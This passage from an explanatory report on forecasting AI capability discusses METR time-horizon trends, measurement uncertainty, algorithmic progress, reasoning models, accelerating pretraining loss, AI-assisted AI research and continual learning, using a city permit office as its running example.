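| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.7 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months |

A forecaster in February 2026 could therefore say only that, sometime between July 2026 and the end of 2028, AI would reach a 50% chance of success on the kind of work METR tests.

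In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

On 20 November METR published new measurements from a test suite that now includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Drawing on reporting by the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, though the models did worse than people on open-ended tasks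 that call for judgment.

If a working week means 40 hours, the result falls between the two paths from February. Nine months of growth from 12 hours would give about 29 hours at the slow pace and 68 at the fast one. METR still finds the fast pace, which would fit the result if the starting figure of 12 hours was too high, as it could easily have been. Counting back from 40 hours at 3.6 months per doubling puts the February horizon at about seven hours, well inside the interval. METR had got 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 when it left out the tasks it had made public. The close match may be luck, since "about a working week" is a rough figure and the tasks have changed.

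The plan-checking software is two doublings away from 40 hours, which means it would arrive in June 2027 at the fast pace or January 2028 at the slow one. The earliest date in the February range has already passed. The new range is narrower mainly because the target is closer, and it doesn't account for error in the 40-hour estimate. If the true figure could be anywhere from half to twice that estimate, as was common in METR's earlier estimates, the range widens to between 4 and 21 months from now.

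Cotra's January forecast has held up better than its withdrawal suggested. A 40-hour horizon is at the forecast's 80th percentile, and the revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high unless a newer model does much better.

### What else widens the range

Some doubts about time horizons affect forecast dates less than one might expect. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve for Opus 4.6, and reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the usual curve, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only raise its success rate.

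Estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than they seem, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same analysis, an error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

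Because growth is exponential, even a large measurement error shifts the forecast date fairly little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) points out that if the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, arrival dates would move by only about two years. An error of 35% therefore matters little. But any real tenfold difference between kinds of work, or between standards of success, shifts the date by one to two years.

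| What changes | Effect on the horizon | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve | Up to 35% shorter | 2 months | 4 months |
| The speed of the people timed | 2.3 times shorter or longer | 4 months | 8 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | About 10 times shorter for Opus 4.6 | 12 months | 23 months |
| A kind of work where AI is far weaker | For example, 100 times shorter | 24 months | 47 months |

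The third row matters to almost any organisation, since few would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons at two doublings, so a task that AI managed half the time would reach 80% about 14 months later. For Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, the gap had grown to more than three doublings. Counted from that 80% horizon, the plan-checking software needs about seven doublings, which takes two to four years instead of one to two. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

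The kind of work matters even more. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Horizons are much shorter for visual computer use, where a system has to look at a screen and click through programs as a person would. A permit office with an old case system and scanned drawings has plenty of such work. Large software tasks whose results a computer can check easily are at the other extreme. For these, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026, and puts the 90% horizon at hours or days.

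The company data that Naam set against *AI 2027* give an example of this gap. Extrapolating METR's chart using a broader index of test results gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times, or another seven doublings above, OpenAI's central estimate for research tasks in its own work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio shows how far off a date could be if someone applied the chart directly to office work. It does not measure the error of METR's tests, because the tasks differ.

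Estimates of the doubling time also vary. Greenblatt put it at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR (2026) reported that when it changed its task suite in January 2026, its new estimates for individual models mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Changing the tasks therefore changed the estimated pace more than any of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses of the same tasks did.

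Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equally big step. They estimate from the data how much harder tasks get for AI as the time a human needs rises, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. No one knows whether difficulty stays flat or rises steeply between 40 and 160 hours.

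Long tasks may also be easier than their length implies. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, systems that can do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing others. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

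### Why steady progress can look sudden

Even if the horizon grows steadily, an organisation may see no change for a long time and then a lot at once. An example is a task that takes a person eight hours, assuming a slope of 1 in METR's formula.

| 50% time horizon | Success rate on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% |
| 2 hours | 20% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 67% |
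| 32 hours | 80% |
| 64 hours | 89% |

Suppose the permit office runs a trial of AI every year and will use a system only if it succeeds at least 85% of the time. AI fails the trial when the horizon is one hour, and still fails after the horizon has doubled five times, to 32 hours. It passes after the next doubling. An office that recorded only whether AI passed would conclude that AI had suddenly learned the task, when it could have anticipated the pass by recording success rates.

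The table also shows why low scores deserve attention. On METR's curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of similar size to a rise from 10% to 20%, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24 and from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, respectively. On a test with 50 problems, the rise from 2% to 4% is one extra correct answer, which is easy to dismiss as luck and sometimes is luck. Todd's rule of thumb that low scores double holds for the same reason, but it stops working near the middle of the scale, where one more doubling of the horizon takes a score of 50% to 67%, not 100%.

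Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models had it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit arithmetic answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores about 8%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models'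 scores rose smoothly with model size.

Partial credit on a test shows a forecaster that a model is improving before it gets whole answers right, but a city that needs all five digits of a fee to be right still gets nothing useful until late in that improvement.

Later work tried to predict scores on particular tests. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with far less computing power, but warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. Scores on multiple-choice tests proved harder to predict. Schaeffer and other colleagues found that this was because a score depends on the probability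 the model gives each wrong option as well as the right answer, and the probabilities of the wrong options follow no simple trend. In all these cases researchers had a fixed test and results from many models, which the permit office won't have for its own files unless it produces them itself.

### How well have trends done?

Despite these doubts, simple trends have predicted AI capability better than most intuitive forecasts. The fast scenario that Greenblatt had thought plausible for 2025 might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. In April, METR had measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Doubling that every seven months would have given around 2 hours 40 minutes by August, and GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Forecasters who doubted that growth would continue also did badly, especially in mathematics, and the median forecast in the 2022 tournament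 did no better than the trend rule.

METR itself predicted in March 2025 that AI would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend of the previous six years continued for another two to four years. Models reached about a week on METR's tests after 20 months, slightly earlier than predicted, but those tests cover a narrower range of work than the prediction did.

The accuracy of the forecast depends on which trend one picks. Doubling every seven months would have raised the length of task AI could complete from five hours in late 2025 to less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what METR went on to measure. Doubling every four months, which is closer to recent experience, gives 40 hours. METR had noted in March 2025 that the trend since 2024 might be the better guide, and that using it brought forward the forecast date for month-long tasks by about two and a half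 years. Nobody could tell from the earlier data which pace would last, because that depended on whether new training methods would keep producing gains.

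## Why are advances in AI methods hard to foresee?

To judge whether new training methods will keep producing gains, a forecaster would need to know something about methods that nobody has invented yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict what people will know in the future. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The claim about future knowledge is close to a matter of logic, because anyone who could spell out a 2030 discovery today would already have made it. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel and, by describing a wheel to explain the prediction, invents it.

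Popper's argument still allows some kinds of prediction. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Researchers can also name a possible advance before they know how to achieve it. In AI, one such advance is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience once a system is in use. And forecasters can estimate how often discoveries occur without knowing what they will be, much as a fire insurer estimates next year's claims without knowing which houses will burn. But the insurer has thousands of past fires to count, and AI has had only a handful of very large changes in method, so any estimate of their rate is uncertain.

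### Waiting for one advance

Suppose AI will be able to decide the permit office's complex cases once researchers find one new method, and that their chance of finding it in the next month stays the same however long they have already searched. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that the method arrives within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where e is about 2.718. With an average wait of five years, there is an 18% chance that the method arrives within a year and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived after eleven and a half years. Even someone who knew the average wait would have to prepare for the method to arrive at any time from next year to more than a decade from now.

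In practice nobody knows the rate. If the average wait is equally likely to be two years or ten, the chance that the method arrives within a year rises to 24%, and the chance that it is still missing after eleven and a half years rises to 16%. Both extremes become more likely because the rate may be fast enough for an early arrival or slow enough for a very late one. The increase in the average wait from five years to six doesn't explain both increases, because a known average of six years would give only 15% for each.

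The number of methods needed matters as much as the rate. The last two rows of this table assume that researchers look for two methods independently, each with an average wait of five years.

| Assumption | Arrival within 1 year | Still waiting after 11.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One method, average wait of 5 years | 18% | 10% |
| One method, average wait of either 2 or 10 years | 24% | 16% |
| Two methods, both needed | 3% | 19% |
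| Two methods, either is enough | 33% | 1% |

Forecasters who are unsure of the rate should also change their forecast as time passes. A forecaster who thinks the average wait for a method is equally likely to be two or ten years should at first expect to wait six years. If five years pass without the method, the probability that the average is ten years rises to 88%, and the expected further wait rises to nine years. People who keep pushing back their date for an advance may therefore be reasoning correctly, including some of those who always put human-level AI decades away.

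The least realistic assumption in this model is that the rate stays constant. Larger research teams or AI systems that help with research could raise it, and harder problems could lower it. If the rate doubled, the chance of finding the one method needed within a year would rise from 18% to 33%.

### Better methods as extra computing power

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives more capability from the same computing power. Researchers often measure it as a multiplier on that power. If a new method gets a given test result with a third of the computing power the old one needed, the multiplier is three. A company that adopts the new method and doubles its computing power can then do what would have taken six times its original computing power with the old method. If the multiplier grew steadily, forecasters could extrapolate it without knowing anything about the inventions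 behind it.

One way to estimate the multiplier is to compare how much computing power went into models from different years and how well they predict text. Anson Ho and colleagues did this for 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. This means methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

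Another way to measure the effect of particular inventions is to train models with and without them. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had implied that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature for less than another tenfold, so the combined gain was less than 100-fold.

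Most of the missing gain came from scale. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolating this to the largest models accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it due to the transformer.

Suppose a method's multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. A university that tests it on a small model may find a multiplier of 1, which means it saves nothing, yet at a million times the computing power the multiplier will be 64. Forecasters can therefore know about a method and still not know how much it will save at a larger scale. Because the savings depend on scale, there is also no single rate of algorithmic progress to extrapolate. Part of the past gain came from building bigger models, so progress could slow if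 companies stopped adding computing power, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

### Reasoning models in 2024

The arrival of reasoning models is the most recent large change in method that forecasters can study with some hindsight. These models write out intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the steps that led to correct answers become more likely. OpenAI released the first widely used one, a preview of o1, in September 2024.

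The underlying ideas were already public. Reinforcement learning had produced a program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and in 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. Popper's argument applies only loosely here, because people could describe the idea in advance. But few outsiders knew how well it would work if a company spent enough on it.

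Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models broke the earlier trend in four measures of capability. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures (Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysis could not identify a single growth rate.

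Even in hindsight, the cause of the acceleration is not entirely clear, because over the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power while answering and trained them to write out their reasoning. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what companies had been training for. Its data also covered only a year before reasoning models, so the analysis may have missed a change in the trend.

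The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. This limitation matters for the permit office because no program can check whether an official was right to allow an extra storey on a protected house.

A forecaster who relied on pretraining loss would have missed reasoning models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. The loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token in text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect this loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic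 の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

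### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In 2026 the loss itself started to fall quickly. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

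If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means that GPT-4o typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. A year at the old pace would raise this to 41%, and a year at the new pace to 47%. Nine months at the new pace lower the loss as much as five years at the old one. If computing power grew steadily, the pace would normally slow rather than quicken, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

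AI may have begun to improve its own training, but that would explain the change that began in February 2026 only if AI was already a substantial help by the autumn of 2025, because pretraining research takes months to show up in a finished model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. That forecast doesn't explain a change that had already begun.

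Another explanation for the sudden fall in loss does not assume that AI helped with the research. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. On this account, people made the discoveries at an ordinary pace, and the loss fell suddenly when OpenAI put them to use and caught up in scale. gw thinks this should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

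Catching up could produce such a drop. Researchers can build up a stock of better methods that a company has not yet used in a large model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) expects very fast growth when a company releases such a stock. The paper considers a deliberate limit on pretraining, but an accidental delay would work the same way. However, the backlog cannot have been two years of progress at the old pace, since that would lower the loss by only 0.044. For gw's account to work, the old pace must have been unusually slow because OpenAI was not using what it knew.

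Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's loss may have fallen faster in 2026 because the company was catching up. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss on 4 December, METR found that its fall had also sped up in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's. Two companies with similar AI tools would differ in this way if one had more catching up to do. The comparison is loose because each company measures loss on its own data, so only the slopes can be compared.

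Part of the break could also be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss, and it acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of problems like these, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions for 2027. If a backlog is responsible, the loss should level off once OpenAI has used its saved-up research and spare computing power, whereas help from AI should continue and perhaps grow. The loss had not levelled off by November, when an unreleased model did even better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but nine months is too short to tell.

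### Why the capability indices show no such break

One would expect a sudden, large improvement in how well models predict text to make their test scores rise faster too, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own, which Kinniment and colleagues presented with their November measurements, starts rising faster at the corresponding time. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, summarises a possible reason that three of the same METR researchers offer in a note of 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. The loss reflects only the first ability, while the indices reflect both, because most of the tests don't limit how much models can write.

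Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 13 of those points might come from better use of long reasoning and two from better prediction. In 2026, seven might come from reasoning and eight from prediction. Prediction's contribution would have quadrupled, but the index would still rise in a straight line. The 2025 figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's index rose from 147 for o3 in April to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed close to GPT-4's.

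METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note that has had less review than its reports. If it is right, a smooth trend in test scores can consist of quite different advances that happened to follow one another, and past steadiness doesn't guarantee that another advance will arrive in time to continue the trend. It would also mean that OpenAI's better base models may not have had their full effect yet, since a company can apply reinforcement learning to them next.

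### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The obvious way to measure AI's effect is to compare people working with and without it, but a reliable comparison can be hard to make. METR ran such an experiment with experienced software developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them 20% slower. It began a larger one in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new data as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and those who expected to benefit most from it were probably the most likely to refuse. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken.

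METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

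Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the main figures. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. AI on its own could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training.

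The acceleration in AI R&D was greater than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had forecast an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that dates from 2024, proposes a simpler explanation. The break in the trend in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, which began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models made the same change in late 2025, so each company's models have sped up only once. If AI assistance had added a second speedup to the one from reasoning models, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

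This reply would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies, because the earlier trend then already contains OpenAI's gain. But it can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen faster in 2026, and reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. Anthropic was also already benefiting somewhat from training after pretraining before the break, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same loss. A late gain from reinforcement learning and help from AI probably both contributed, but the public figures don't show how much each did.

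In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a sudden improvement with Anthropic's first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, the acceleration may have been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay also mentions noise and hiring as possible explanations. One of the eleven researchers METR quotes considered hiring the biggest factor.

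Google DeepMind has made statements that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. The News International reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

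Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may do a large share of the work just to keep progress at the same speed. The statements may also describe different months, or use "significant" and "major" differently. Outsiders don't have the data to tell.

If an advance had an average wait of five years at the old pace, applying METR's range to the waiting-time model gives a 23% chance of finding it within a year with research 1.3 times as fast, 33% at double the pace and 45% at triple. These figures should be treated with some caution because METR measured how quickly scores rise on well-specified tasks. Faster tuning of existing methods could raise these scores without bringing a new kind of method any closer.

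### What outsiders cannot see

The loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in February 2026, but the public didn't find out until November. For those nine months, outside forecasters were extrapolating without one of the most informative measurements available. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data, and they have a commercial reason to withhold it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

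The same conflict limited METR's assessment of Anthropic. The company could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. One Anthropic researcher favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation for the acceleration, but the published text omits it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the point in dispute. Even full access would not have settled everything, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

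Companies also have better models than the ones they sell. According to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders can therefore misjudge how fast AI is improving as well as how good it is now. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed.

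Wrong guesses about computing power also cause a less obvious error, in estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders make these estimates by comparing what a model can do with how much computing power they think was used to train it. The same Chinese report quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that people tend to overestimate that computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, often far fewer. An outsider who assumed three times the true amount would underestimate the efficiency of Anthropic's methods by a factor of three, which is about a year of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues found.

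Small choices of wording can affect how readers understand what companies do publish. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean well short of double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

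Secrets of this kind don't always last. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but in January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. Secrecy therefore mostly shortens the warning that outsiders get, such as a permit office that plans its staffing three years ahead. An advance still has to reach a product, though, before it can affect the office.

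More openness would help only up to a point, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's loss which tasks it will be able to do. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even if the permit office knew next year's loss exactly, it would have to try the new model on its own files to find out whether the model could handle the protected house beside the stream.

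## How would AI that learns on the job change the forecast?

Of the possible advances that forecasters can already name, continual learning may matter most to an office whose work depends on local knowledge. Today's systems have only partial versions of it, and nobody knows when they will have the rest. This makes it harder to predict when the office's work will change, and continual learning would also affect how it changes.

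### Why an official improves and a model does not

A new official in the permit office is slow in January. By June the official knows that the stream floods the gardens on one side of the street, that the fire service wants staircases drawn at a larger scale, and which architects forget the drainage plan. The official learned these things from mistakes, colleagues' remarks and refusals that an appeal board overturned.

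A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Companies normally freeze the weights when they release a model. The model can still adapt within a session, because its output also depends on its context, the text it is processing at that moment. If an official corrects its first three decision letters, the fourth will often be better. But the weights stay the same, so the next session begins where the first one did. Unless somebody supplies the information, the model has no more information about the street on its thousandth application than on its first.

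Developers have several substitutes for learning on the job. The simplest is a long context, which keeps the whole history of the work in the model's input, but it has a size limit and costs more as it grows. The system can also write notes for itself and read them at the start of the next session, though it loses whatever the notes leave out. With retrieval, software stores past cases and looks up those that resemble the present one.

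A maintenance chatbot on a production line at Bosch, the German engineering company, works by retrieval. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports that it gave 10,664 answers in its first eight months. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate could be higher, since users may not notice every mistake. Staff also use the feedback to find machines whose repair history is missing from the data it searches, so the system improves without any improvement in the underlying model.

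Developers can also retrain the model from time to time on records of its work. This comes closest to what happens in an employee's head, but it has a long-standing problem.

### Forgetting

Researchers showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it learns something new, because both are stored in the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a new test of AI agents, traces work on this "catastrophic forgetting" from then until now.

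*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) shows how a robot can gradually forget a task as it learns others. The robot first learned to make a sandwich in four steps. After learning one more task, it left out the steak. After three, it dropped the bread beside the plate, and after four, it could not complete any step. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training. With replay, the robot could still make the sandwich after learning four more tasks, though it placed ingredients more clumsily.

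Replay helps language models too, but less completely. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model that updated its own weights with six sets of facts, one after another, retained 12.6% of the facts without replay and 31.0% with it. The model retained about twice as many as that when it trained on all the facts together. Replay also requires the old data, which an office may have to delete for privacy reasons.

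Systems with frozen weights can also forget if people or software keep revising their instructions. *ESCROW* (2026) put an AI agent for business workflows through four rounds of revision based on feedback from real use. When revisions were made without a record of earlier fixes, the agent's success rate on old cases fell from 85.7% to 70% because new revisions brought back old faults. When each revision had to preserve the earlier fixes, the rate stayed near 84%.

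### Patel's argument and Kokotajlo's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a main reason why AI had not transformed office work. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy the podcast's transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These short tasks consist entirely of language, so they should suit a language model. Patel rated the models' work five out of ten and still hired people, because people get better at the work.

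Patel compared using AI to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never practised, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel argued that the difficulty of getting humanlike labour out of the models, not stodgy management, had kept the largest companies from rebuilding their work around AI. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped that month. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of job.

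Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast's comments that this was their only serious disagreement, and gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers first and then speed up AI research, so that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. Until then, companies could retrain their models every week, and eventually every day, on data from real use as a stopgap.

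They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly accelerate research before it can learn on the job. If a good researcher depends on months of accumulated experience, AI's inability to learn on the job will slow the research needed to overcome it. If AI can make up for inexperience by running far more experiments, Kokotajlo's order of events is plausible.

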